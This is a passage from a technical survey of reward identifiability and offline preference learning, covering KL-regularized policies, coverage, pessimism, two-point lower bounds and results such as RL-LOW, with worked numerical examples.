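| Reward for replacing an old engine | −0.69 | −2.49 | −2.14 |
| Reward for keeping a new engine | −0.11 | 1.89 | 1.50 |
| Reward for replacing a new engine | −2.30 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
| Old engines replaced in an ordinary month | 50% | 50% | 50% |
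| Old engines replaced in the final month | 50% | 14% | 19% |

In the first column, replacing an old engine costs no more than keeping it. In the second, it costs 1.8 more, and the owner does it to have a new engine next month. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the business continues. But in the last month before it closes, when the future no longer counts, the first predicts that the owner will replace half of the old engines, and the second predicts only 14%.

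Some questions have the same answer under all three rewards. For example, if the engine starts old, always keeping it earns 14.5 points more in total discounted reward than always replacing it, whichever column is the true reward. The difference is the same because the shaping terms cancel from one month to the next, except for the first, $h(s_0)$, which all policies share. Van der Laan and colleagues prove in general that the log-policy reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. This reward also predicts what the person would do if some options were removed and the others kept their effects.

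Economists often choose one reward from the class by fixing the payoff of an anchor action in every state, such as replacing the engine in Rust's application. Magnac and Thesmar showed that such an anchor identifies all other rewards. In the example, giving replacement the same payoff for both kinds of engine leads to the third column. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because whatever policy is observed, some anchored reward fits it. But the final-month forecast changes with the anchor, so the assumed payoff has to be correct for a forecast of this kind.

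A second environment can replace this assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward function, but their discount factors or the effects of their actions differ enough, their combined behaviour identifies the reward up to a single constant. Here, the final month is the second environment. If the owner replaces 14% of old engines in that month, the second column is correct up to a constant. But if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward.

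### Which ambiguities change the best action

A learner doesn't need to know the reward function exactly if all the candidates lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues make this into a general condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, with no limit on their amount, and $g(R)$ the decision we would make if we knew $R$. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions,

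$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

This condition covers every possible log. A weaker condition is enough to identify the best action from a single log, namely that the action is optimal under every reward function consistent with that log.

The free constant for each prompt passes this test if the decision is how to respond to that prompt, because it changes neither the best response nor the best KL-regularized policy. It can still matter for other decisions. Latham and Moharrami study a policy that should serve one group of users while keeping the average reward of a second, protected group from falling below a threshold. If that group's average is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, adding 0.3 to all its rewards makes the policy acceptable without changing any predicted choice. Requiring a minimum improvement over the reference policy avoids the problem, because the constants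 cancel in the difference. Latham and Moharrami note, however, that this is a different requirement.

Constants also matter when a response affects which prompt comes next. Suppose an assistant can answer at once or ask a clarifying question, with separate reward models for the opening prompt and the follow-up. Adding 5 to every reward at the follow-up changes no comparison within a prompt, but it raises the total reward for asking the question by 5, which can lead an assistant that maximizes total reward to ask instead of answer. Shaping would offset this by subtracting the expected gain from the reward at the earlier step, but a free constant has no such correction.

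People could instead compare complete conversations that start from the same prompt. Their choices would determine the differences in total reward between conversations, but not how each total divides between turns. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that such comparisons can be enough to learn a good policy when the goal is to maximize total reward.

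Ambiguity about rewards that is harmless in one environment can cause serious errors in a new one, as in the owner's final month. Cao and colleagues relate this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model of the old rules may predict badly. The problem is larger if rewards can depend on what happens after an action. Suppose 90% of patients recover after a treatment, the other 10% have a side effect, and doctors' behaviour implies an average reward of 0.8. The rewards could be 1 for recovery and −1 for the side effect, or 0.5 and 3.5. In a hospital where half of the patients have the side effect and the other half recover, the average reward is 0 with the first pair and 2 with the second.

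Skalse and colleagues prove that if behaviour reveals only average rewards under the old probabilities, the learned reward could have any average wherever the probabilities change. Comparisons of individual outcomes avoid this problem. If people compare a patient who recovered with one who had the side effect, their choices determine the difference between the two rewards. The rewards of outcomes that never occurred in the old environment are still undetermined, as C's is when nobody compares it with anything.

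Whether C's missing reward matters depends on the decision and on what else we know. The log that compares only A with B rules out B as the best response, because A is always better, but C could be better still. If we also know from another source that C is no better than B, then A is best under every remaining reward function, and always answering A is optimal even though C's reward is still unknown. The best KL-regularized policy, however, still depends on C's reward. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta=1$, it gives A a probability of 58% if C is as good as B, and close to 73% if C is far worse.

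Without that extra knowledge, C acts as a confusing alternative. Suppose C is one point better than A in one world and one point worse in another. Both worlds produce logs with the same distribution, so the KL divergence between their log distributions is zero for every $n$. A policy that gives C with probability $p$ loses at least $1-p$ in the first world and at least $p$ in the second, so it loses at least half a point of reward in one of them. An online learner could avoid this bound by comparing C with A a few times, but more records of A against B would not change the bound.

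## Which bandit assumptions fail when the data were logged in advance?

If the log does include response C a few times, we still need to know whether that is enough to tell if C is the best response. The two-point proof of logarithmic regret answers this kind of question for an online learner, but it relies on five features of the bandit problem that logged choices usually lack.

### Five assumptions in the two-point proof

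In that proof, arm 1 has reward 0 and arm 2 has mean reward $-\Delta$ or $+\Delta$. The logged version has two responses, A and B, and A's reward is higher than B's by $\Delta$ in one world and lower by $\Delta$ in the other.

| Assumption | How the online proof uses it | What replaces it when choices are logged |
|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses what to observe | It decides how often to pull arm 2 | The log compares A with B in a fixed share $w$ of its $n$ records |
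| Observing costs reward | Each pull of arm 2 loses $\Delta$ in the minus world | Reading a record costs nothing, but $n$ is limited |
| The learner sees rewards | A pull of arm 2 gives $2\Delta^2$ of evidence | A choice gives about $\Delta^2/2$ |
| Data come from the policy being improved | The learner's own rule cancels from the likelihood ratio | The logging policy cancels only if it is the same in both worlds |
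| The goal is reward alone | A wrong pull loses $\Delta$ | With a KL penalty, the learner can hedge, and a strong penalty makes errors cheap |

The online proof obtains $\log T$ by minimizing a bound on regret over the number of times the learner pulls arm 2. In logged data, the number of relevant comparisons is $nw$. The learner neither chooses how many there are nor incurs regret from them, so there is nothing to minimize.

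*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) writes the probability of a preference record as the product of the probability of the prompt, the logging policy's probability of each response, and the probability of the label. Only the label depends directly on people's preferences. The other factors cancel, as in the fourth row, if the logging policy is the same in both worlds, but it might not be. Suppose the responses came from an earlier model trained on the true rewards with $\eta=10$ and an even reference policy. With $\Delta=0.2$, that model gives the better response 88% of the time. One logged response then carries about 1.5 units of evidence, 76 times as much as one choice between A and B. A learner can use this evidence only if it knows how the earlier model was trained.

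A similar problem arises when actions affect later states. How often a policy reaches a state then depends on the unknown environment, so visit frequencies can contain information that no recorded transition does. For this reason, Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, treats records whose states and actions come from a fixed distribution separately from whole trajectories of the reference policy.

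Online data also change as the policy changes. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that the standard policy-gradient formula requires samples from the current policy. An online learner that overrates a response will soon give it more often and see lower rewards than it predicted. A learner with a fixed log can shift towards the same response without getting the data that would correct the error.

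### The two-point bound for a fixed log

Suppose the log's other records have the same distribution in both worlds. The KL divergence between the two possible logs is then $nw$ times the information in one comparison of A with B, which we can write as $\mathrm{kl}(p,1-p)$ if A wins with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. By the testing inequality that Bubeck and colleagues used online, any rule that reads the log and picks A or B satisfies, in at least one world,

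$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong action})\;\ge\;\tfrac14\,\exp\big(-n\,w\,\mathrm{kl}(p,1-p)\big).$$

With choice probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, one comparison gives $0.1\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.0201$ units. The table compares the bound with the error of a majority vote, which is the best rule in this symmetric problem.

| Share of records comparing A with B | Records | Expected comparisons of A with B | Lower bound on error | Error of a majority vote |
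|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 3.4% | about 16% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | below one in a billion | 0.07% |
| One in a million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 25% | just under 50% |

In the last row, the log has 100,000 records, but there is a 90% chance that none of them compares A with B, in which case the learner has to guess.

The bound is correct but loose. Its exponent is four times that of the majority vote, whose error falls roughly like $e^{-0.005m}$ after $m$ comparisons. Most errors come from logs in which the choices happen to split about evenly, and such logs are more common than one would estimate from the KL divergence. Balsubramani's sharper testing step, which keeps $(\int\sqrt{pq})^2$, halves the exponent and raises the bound in the first row to 9%. This gain doesn't shrink as it did online, because the learner can't adapt what it observes when the log is fixed.

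To keep the error below $\delta$ in both worlds, the log needs at least

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log\big(1/(4\delta)\big)}{w\,\mathrm{kl}(p,1-p)}$$

records. For an error of 1%, this means 160 comparisons of A with B, which takes 16,000 records if $w$ is 1% and 160 million if it is one in a million. (A majority vote actually needs about 540 comparisons.) Each further tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds another 115 comparisons to the bound.

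With logged data, the logarithm appears in the number of samples needed for a given confidence, and the learner incurs no regret while it learns. This logarithm is closely related to the one in online regret. Online, the number of rounds $T$ sets the target error probability at about $1/T$. With logged data, whoever uses the final policy chooses the error probability $\delta$. If the policy will answer a million prompts and loses 0.2 on each wrong answer, the expected total loss is $200{,}000\,\delta$. Keeping that loss near 1 again takes a number of comparisons proportional to the logarithm of the number of prompts.

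A KL penalty changes how much a mistake costs. With an even reference policy, the best compromise between the two worlds is to leave the reference policy as it is, which loses $\frac1\eta\log\cosh(\eta\Delta/2)$ in each. The same argument then shows that in at least one world

$$\text{suboptimality}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{\eta\Delta}{2}\Big)\,\exp\big(-n\,w\,\mathrm{kl}(p,1-p)\big).$$

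For $\Delta=0.2$ and the log in the first row, the bound is 0.0003 at $\eta=1$ and 0.003 at $\eta=10$. It approaches 0.007 as the penalty disappears. Under a strong penalty, a learner that ignores the log loses very little, because even perfect knowledge would barely change the policy.

### Exponentially small errors with related responses

Chen and Tan's *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* extends this kind of calculation to many prompts and responses. Response $i$ to prompt $k$ has reward $\langle\phi(k,i),\theta\rangle$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each pair of responses makes up a fixed share of the log. The learner names one response for each prompt. Its loss, which Chen and Tan call simple regret, is the gap of the named response averaged over prompts, with no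 KL penalty.

Their algorithm, RL-LOW (Reinforcement Learning with Locally Optimal Weights), works as follows:

1. For every pair in the log, it turns the win rate into log-odds, which estimate the reward difference. It first clips extreme win rates to the range that a known bound on rewards allows, since a pair with a 100% win rate would otherwise have infinite log-odds.
2. To compare two responses, it writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the feature differences in the log. Many sets of weights $u$ usually work, so it picks the set with the smallest $\sum u^2/N$, where $N$ is each pair's share of the log. This sum measures how noisy the estimate is.
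3. It adds up the log-odds with these weights, and names the response that comes out ahead of all others.

Let $\gamma_{k,i}$ be the smallest value of that sum when the algorithm compares response $i$ with the best response to prompt $k$, and let $\Delta_{k,i}$ be the gap. The hardness of the problem is

$$H=\max_{k,\,i}\ \frac{\gamma_{k,i}}{\Delta_{k,i}^2},$$

where $i$ ranges over the suboptimal responses. Chen and Tan prove that for large enough $n$, the expected loss is at most $\exp(-n/(cH))$. The constant $c$ depends only on the bound on rewards. The algorithm doesn't need to know $H$.

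In the writing assistant's log, about 40% of records compare A with B, 10% compare A with C, and 8% compare B with C. If the responses share no features, comparing A with C directly has a noise of 1/0.1 = 10, and comparing them indirectly through B has a noise of 1/0.4 + 1/0.08 = 15. The best mixture gives the direct comparison a weight of 0.6 and the indirect one 0.4, which reduces the noise to 6. For A and B, the best mixture has a noise of 2.25. Dividing by the squared gaps gives 24 for C and 56 for B, so $H$ is the larger value, 56. B is harder to rule out than C, even though the log has far more data on it, because its gap is smaller.

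In an online bandit, every suboptimal arm adds its own term to the regret. With logged data, only the hardest response matters, because its error probability shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates the others.

### Why the exponent cannot improve

The matching lower bound is another two-point test. Start from a problem in which one response is clearly the hardest to rule out. Chen and Tan change $\theta$ so that this response gains $2\Delta$ relative to the best one and overtakes it by $\Delta$. Many changes to $\theta$ would do this, and they choose the one that affects the logged choices least. The evidence against it is at most a constant times

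$$n\cdot\frac{(2\Delta)^2}{\gamma}\;=\;\frac{4n}{H}.$$

The same $\gamma$ appears in both bounds because finding the least noisy estimate and finding the alternative that is hardest to detect are two forms of the same optimization problem. The expected losses in the two worlds therefore sum to at least $\exp(-n/(c'H))$ for large $n$, where $c'$ is another constant. For two responses that share no features with others, $H$ is $1/(w\Delta^2)$, and the exponent in the simple two-point bound is about $n/(2H)$.

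The theorem applies only when the hardest response is at least four times as hard as any other, which isn't true of the writing assistant's log. But such problems exist for every value of $H$, so no algorithm can have a better dependence on $H$ across all problems. Chen and Tan also prove that if the logged feature differences don't determine all reward differences, then some pair of worlds keeps the loss from vanishing for any algorithm.

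The experiments are small and use simulated choices. Chen and Tan took two prompts with ten responses each, described by five features, and compared every pair equally often. The gaps between successive responses were 0.05. Over 200 runs, RL-LOW did worse than Pessimistic MLE when the log was small and better above about 150 samples. Pessimistic MLE is an earlier method that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao designed to have good worst-case guarantees. At 150 samples, each of the 90 pairs has been compared only about twice, so the estimates rely heavily on the shared features. The exponential guarantee applies only once $n$ is large enough, and the theorem gives no threshold.

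One extension in the paper adds random noise to the win rates so that nobody can infer an individual's choice from the output. For large logs, the order of the exponent stays the same. Another extension covers decisions over several steps, provided the effects of actions are known. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) studies multi-step problems in which the learner sees rewards. Its bound falls only in proportion to $1/(\Delta_{\min}n)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap and $n$ is the number of episodes, but it needs only partial coverage and allows data from a policy that changed during collection.

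No algorithm can be the best on every problem, including RL-LOW with its matching bounds, according to Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study logs of numerical rewards. Suppose a log has 400 unit-variance Gaussian rewards from each of two arms whose means differ by 0.5. Picking the arm with the higher average fails about 8 times in ten trillion. A second rule, which first adds one standard error (0.05) to arm 1's average, fails about 200 times less often if arm 1 is best and over 100 times more often if arm 2 is best. The second rule's worst-case loss over all gaps is still within a constant factor of the minimum. The ratio between the two rules' failure rates grows without limit as the log gets longer, so no rule stays within a constant factor of the best one on every problem.

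In the online setting, by contrast, some algorithms attain the Lai–Robbins constant on every problem in the class. Xiao and colleagues' negative result is compatible with Chen and Tan's theorem, which compares exponents only up to constant factors. In the example, favouring arm 1 changes the exponent from 25 to about 30, a relative difference that vanishes as the log grows.

### Three roles for one policy

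In preference training, a single model often writes the responses that people compare, serves as the reference policy in the penalty, and is the starting point for training. These roles are easy to confuse because software often combines them. In the training runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), no reference policy was specified, so the software used a frozen copy of the starting model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of its starting model as the reference, but gets its preference evidence from other models.

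**Source of the log.** Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, note that coverage is automatically finite if the logging policy is also the reference policy, because the best policy only reweights that policy's responses. Otherwise, finite coverage is an extra assumption. Suppose the reference policy gives the assistant's three responses equal probability, but the logging policy gives C only once in a million. At $\eta=1$, the best policy gives C 25% of the time, 250,000 times as often as the logging policy does. The penalty then pulls the learner towards a response for which it has almost no data.

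Even with a shared policy, automatic coverage weakens over several steps. Liu proves that with random transitions, an event with probability $p$ under the best policy may have a probability as low as a constant times a higher power of $p$ under the reference policy. If that power were 1.5, an event that happens once in 10,000 runs of the best policy could appear in the log about once in a million runs.

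A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage either, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1% and scales down the others, its divergence from the reference policy is 0.08, but the coverage ratio is 10,000.

**Reference policy.** The reference policy affects the result even with unlimited logged data. Suppose it gives a rejected response 20 times as often as the preferred one, and people choose the preferred one five times out of six. At $\eta=1$, the best policy still gives the rejected response four times as often. In direct preference optimization, the training signal for such a record weakens as the policy approaches this ratio. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction" and treats it as a flaw. But it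 follows from the KL-regularized objective, so the remedy depends on whether the reference policy's preference for that response should count. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), direct preference optimization outperformed an alternative without a reference policy only when the strength of the KL penalty was well tuned.

The KL-regularized objective has a unique best policy, so the starting point would make no difference if training always reached that policy and the data identified all the relevant rewards. *BA-DPO* (2026) shows how the starting point can matter when the data don't identify them. The method is meant to separate annotators' shared bias towards an attribute from the policy's own tendency to produce it, but the choices determine only the sum of the two. Training starts at the reference policy and the bias estimate adjusts faster than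 the policy does, so the estimate accounts for almost all of the change, and the policy produces the attribute at close to the reference policy's rate. A different starting point or learning rate could divide the same sum differently.

Developers may also repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest trained one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each exact round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$, so ten rounds at $\eta=1$ have the same effect as one round at $\eta=10$. In the writing-assistant example, A's probability rises from 56% after one round to 90% after ten. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves for a related training method that if the reference policy is always the latest one, the policy ends up giving only the top response when preferences have a consistent order. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can oscillate.

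### When the logging policy is unknown

People who reuse public preference data may not know which models wrote the responses, or how often each model would have produced them. They can still fit a reward model, because the likelihood of the labels doesn't include the logging probabilities. The pessimistic algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse for logged rewards doesn't need these probabilities either, since it uses counts of how often each action appears. But with long texts almost every response appears once, so the counts are little help in judging which kinds of response the log covers. It is also hard to check whether a policy's coverage ratio is 3 or 250,000 without the logging probabilities.

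If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted rewards can depend on the logging policy. Chen and colleagues note that direct preference optimization has the same solution for every logging policy that gives all responses some probability, but only if the model holds. In general, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against responses drawn from the logging policy. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and the logging policy gives A and B equally often. If C makes up less than one ninth of the logged responses, the fit ranks A first. Above one ninth, it ranks B first because B beats C so often, even though most people prefer A to B. More data from the same logging policy would only make the learner more confident in that ranking.

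## How well can a learner act from logs alone?

The two-point bound for a fixed log limits how reliably a learner can tell two responses apart. When there are many responses, some may appear thousands of times in the log and others once or never. How much the learner loses then depends on which responses a good policy chooses.

### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

For a single prompt, the coverage of a target policy $\pi$ is

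$$C(\pi)=\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the logging policy. Smaller values are better. A coverage of 5 means that the logging policy gives every response at least a fifth as often as $\pi$ does. With several prompts, the maximum runs over prompts too.

Best-policy coverage is the value of this formula for $\pi^\star$, and from here on $C$ without an argument means that value. All-policy coverage is the formula's largest value over all policies the learner might consider. Researchers call them single-policy and all-policy concentrability.

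In the writing assistant's log, where the responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the best policy for $\eta=1$ has coverage of 1.13. A policy that always gives the weakest response has coverage of 10. If the logging policy, which is also the reference policy, gave that response only once in a million times, all-policy coverage would rise to a million, while best-policy coverage would still be about 1.1.

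Covering the best policy's responses well is therefore a much weaker requirement. But those responses are unknown, and the learner has to find them without choosing a response whose reward it has badly overestimated.

### A perfect record from a single comparison

By 2023, maximum likelihood was already known to estimate Bradley–Terry rewards accurately in the directions that the log covers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that this accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. They proved that on one problem with four responses, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every number $n>1$ of logged comparisons. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

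Such a failure can happen, for example, when a log has 100,000 comparisons, of which 99,000 compare response A with response B and the other 1,000 each compare A with a different response. Every response other than A has a true reward one point below A's, so it beats A with probability 27%. About 270 of the 1,000 rare responses therefore win their only comparison. Maximum likelihood gives these the highest rewards the model allows, so a learner that maximizes the fitted reward picks one of them and gets one point less than it would with A.

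The best policy is to always answer A, and A makes up half of the logged responses, so best-policy coverage is 2. A longer log doesn't help if it contains more responses that appear only once, as often happens when responses are long.

A pessimistic learner avoids the mistake by judging each response by a low estimate of its score. A response that won its only comparison could, at the 95% level, have a true win rate of only 5%, which would put it 2.9 points below A. With 1,000 such responses, the learner needs a stricter level, which lowers their low estimates further. The learner knows A's advantage over B to within about 0.01. A therefore has the highest low estimate.

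For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all weights $\theta$ that are close enough to $\hat\theta$ to be plausible. The allowed distance is small in directions in which the logged pairs differ often, and large in the others.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any plausible $\theta$ gives it, measured relative to a fixed baseline.
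4. Return the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The third step needs a baseline because choices don't fix the zero point of the rewards. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides information about the weight on the second feature but not the first, so only prior bounds on the weights limit the possible error in either response's absolute reward. The error in the difference between their rewards is small, and the decision requires only that difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the log as the baseline.

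A learner can keep its loss within a multiple of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the logged feature differences cover the best policy's average features. No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. The upper bound also includes a factor that the lower bound lacks, the inverse slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible reward difference. If that difference is 5 points, the factor is about 150, so guaranteeing the same loss takes about 22,600 times as many comparisons as it would without the factor.

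### Pessimism with a KL penalty

Ji and colleagues analyse a pessimistic algorithm for logs of numerical rewards, under the assumption that the reference policy also produced the log. The problem has $S$ prompts and $K$ responses to each. (They write $A$ for the number of responses.) For an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Count how often each response to each prompt appears in the log. Call this $N$.
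2. Average the rewards of each response.
3. Subtract $\sqrt{4\log(2SK/\delta)/N}$ from the average. A response that never appears gets an average of 0 and a deduction of 1.
4. Treat the results as the true rewards, and return the best KL-regularized policy for them.

Suppose the assistant's log has 1,000 rewards, with 500, 400 and 100 for its three responses, and $\delta$ is 5%. The deductions are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.44. If the averages equal the true means, the pessimistic rewards are 0.60, 0.38 and −0.14. At $\eta=1$, the algorithm gives the responses probabilities of 0.576, 0.369 and 0.055, compared with 0.563, 0.369 and 0.068 under the best policy. The loss is only 0.0016. Deducting the same amount from every response would not change the probabilities, so pessimism affects the policy only when the log has more rewards for some responses than others.

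The proof starts from the same inequality as the proof for online optimism, which bounds the loss above by $\eta$ times the average squared error of the estimate $\hat r$ under some policy between the learner's and the best one. With logs, we want to take this average under the best policy, because that is the policy we assumed the log covers. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that pessimism makes this possible.

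Write $D=\hat r-r$ for the error, which is never positive if the estimate is pessimistic. Let $\pi_t$ be the best policy for the reward $r+tD$, so that $\pi_0$ is the best policy and $\pi_1$ is the learner's. Differentiating the average squared error gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[D^2]=\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[D^3]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[D^2]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[D]\Big)\le 0.$$

The bracket is the covariance of $D^2$ and $D$. Since $D$ is never positive, $D^2$ falls as $D$ rises, so the covariance can't be positive. The average squared error is therefore largest at $t=0$, under the best policy.

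### Two rates

The strong-penalty rate follows in one line. For a single prompt, response $y$ appears about $n\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times, so the squared error of its estimate is of order $1/(n\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{loss}\;\lesssim\;\eta\sum_y\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\le\;\frac{\eta KC}{n}.$$

Under a weak penalty, this quadratic bound is larger than one that uses the errors themselves:

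$$\text{loss}\;\lesssim\;\sum_y\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\sqrt{n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac Cn}\sum_y\sqrt{\pi^\star(y)}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{KC}{n}}.$$

With $S$ prompts, $SK$ replaces $K$ in both bounds. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match these up to logarithmic factors, so no other algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee at either penalty strength. The two rates cross at $\eta=\sqrt{n/(SKC)}$.

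With 100,000 logged rewards, one prompt, ten responses, a coverage of 5 and $\eta=8$, the strong-penalty rate is 8 × 50 / 100,000 = 0.004, and the weak-penalty rate is $\sqrt{50/100{,}000}\approx0.022$. The two rates are equal near $\eta=45$, so the strong-penalty rate applies here, and the curvature of the objective reduces the loss by a factor of more than five. Ten times as much data would divide the strong-penalty rate by 10 but the weak-penalty rate by only 3.2.

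These numbers are useful for comparing rates, but they don't predict the actual loss. The two upper bounds are about 18 and 2 at 95% confidence once the proof's constants and logarithms are included. Neither guarantees anything, because the loss can't exceed 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### Why changing one response is not enough

The usual lower-bound proof compares two worlds that differ in the reward of a single response $y$, which must be the unique best response in at least one of them. Under a weak penalty, the best policy in that world gives $y$ almost all the probability, so $C$ is about $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $y$ appears about $n/C$ times in the log. The learner can't detect a gap of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, which gives a lower bound of the same order. For the numbers above, this bound is 0.007 instead of 0.022.

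Adding more responses doesn't strengthen this argument, because their number affects it only through the coverage. With a uniform reference policy, for instance, $C$ is close to $K$ when one of the $K$ responses is uniquely best.

Ji and colleagues derive the missing factor from cases where several responses tie for best. Suppose the reference policy gives 12 responses equal probability, four are tied for best, and the other eight are slightly worse. Without a penalty, an optimal policy could always give the same one of the four. Even a very weak KL penalty makes the best policy divide its probability equally among all four, so its coverage is only 12/4 = 3. But each response appears only $n/12$ times in the logs, so the learner can't reliably detect gaps of order $\sqrt{12/n}$. Its loss can therefore be of that order, while a proof based on coverage alone would give $\sqrt{3/n}$.

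The proof pairs each world with others in which one good response and one bad response trade places. The two worlds in a pair produce similar logs, so the learner's probability of picking any given response differs by at most a constant factor between them. Each time the learner picks a response that is good in one world, it makes a mistake in another. Counting all possible swaps shows that, in at least one world, the learner picks a bad response with probability of order 8/12, roughly as if it were choosing at random. The comparison has to be multiplicative because a learner that spreads its choices over many responses picks each one so rarely that an ordinary bound on the difference between two probabilities would be too coarse.

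Ties also make the problem easier, since any of the tied responses will do. If $M$ of $K$ responses are bad and the log covers all responses equally, choosing the highest average reward loses about $M/\sqrt{Kn}$. With one bad response out of ten and 100,000 samples, the loss is about 0.001. The construction balances this effect against the lower coverage and works best when about two thirds of the responses are bad. An uneven reference policy adds the dependence on $C$. For strong penalties, Ji and colleagues instead make many responses uncertain at once, as in the online proof.

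### Other penalties and longer tasks

Earlier guarantees for a learner with logged data and a KL penalty required order $1/\epsilon^2$ samples under best-policy coverage, or order $1/\epsilon$ under all-policy coverage, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss. Zhao and colleagues showed that order $1/\epsilon$ is enough under best-policy coverage, and that the required number must grow in proportion to $C$ on some problems. Their result also covers large families of related responses, for which a term for the size of the family replaces the count of separate responses.

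They also studied penalties with more curvature than KL. The main example is the chi-squared penalty, $\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1)^2]$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives its best policy,

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\{0,\;1+\eta(r(y)-\lambda)\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For rewards between 0 and 1, this policy never gives a response more than $1+\eta$ times as often as the reference policy does. With the KL penalty, the limit is $e^\eta$. At $\eta=8$, the two limits are 9 and 2,981.

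For this penalty, Zhao and colleagues bound the loss by $\eta$ times the average squared error under the reference policy. That policy produced the log, so the average is small without an assumption about coverage. The learner needs on the order of $\eta/\epsilon$ samples, multiplied by the term for the size of the reward family, and can use the fitted rewards without pessimism. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compared a uniform reference policy with one that gave the label 0 more than half the time. As the log grew, the difference in loss between the two disappeared quickly under the chi-squared penalty and more slowly under KL.

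The literature calls the reversed KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, forward KL. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that order $1/\epsilon$ samples are enough under this penalty too, with pessimism and best-policy coverage. The upper bound includes a factor of $C^2$ and the lower bound doesn't include $C$, so at a coverage of 5 they differ by a factor of 25. This penalty also stays finite when a policy gives responses that the reference policy never produces, so the log can't identify the best policy in general unless we restrict the learner to responses that the reference policy can give.

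Tasks with several steps need more data, because errors accumulate and early actions affect which situations come later. Hao and colleagues study Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every record. For tasks with $H$ steps, they prove that order $1/\epsilon$ samples are enough without pessimism, but the bound includes the factor $e^{\eta H(H+1)}$, which is about $10^{13}$ for five steps and $\eta=1$. A pessimistic version removes this factor, giving a bound of order $\eta H^7SKC/\epsilon$, where $S$ is now the number of states. They don't prove that the exponential factor is unavoidable without pessimism. Unlike most of this work, their analysis allows the logging policy to differ from the reference policy.

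Liu shows that on some tasks in which actions have random effects, any learner needs at least order $\eta H^3SKC/\epsilon$ samples when $\epsilon$ is small, where $H$ is now roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. A pessimistic algorithm attains this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the penalty is strong ($\eta\le 1/(1.4H)$) and the recorded states and actions come from a fixed distribution. For weaker penalties, its general guarantee has an extra factor of $H$.

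All these results on penalized objectives assume in their main theorems that the log contains numerical rewards. The table shows which results cover people's choices.

| Source | Setting | Main feedback | What changes with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | No penalty | Choices | The inverse slope of the logistic curve multiplies the upper bound |
| Ji and colleagues | KL | Rewards | Not covered |
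| Zhao and colleagues | KL and chi-squared | Rewards | Still order $1/\epsilon$, with different constants |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reversed KL | Rewards | Not covered |
| Hao and colleagues | KL, several steps | Rewards | Not covered |
| Liu | KL, several steps | Rewards | Not covered |
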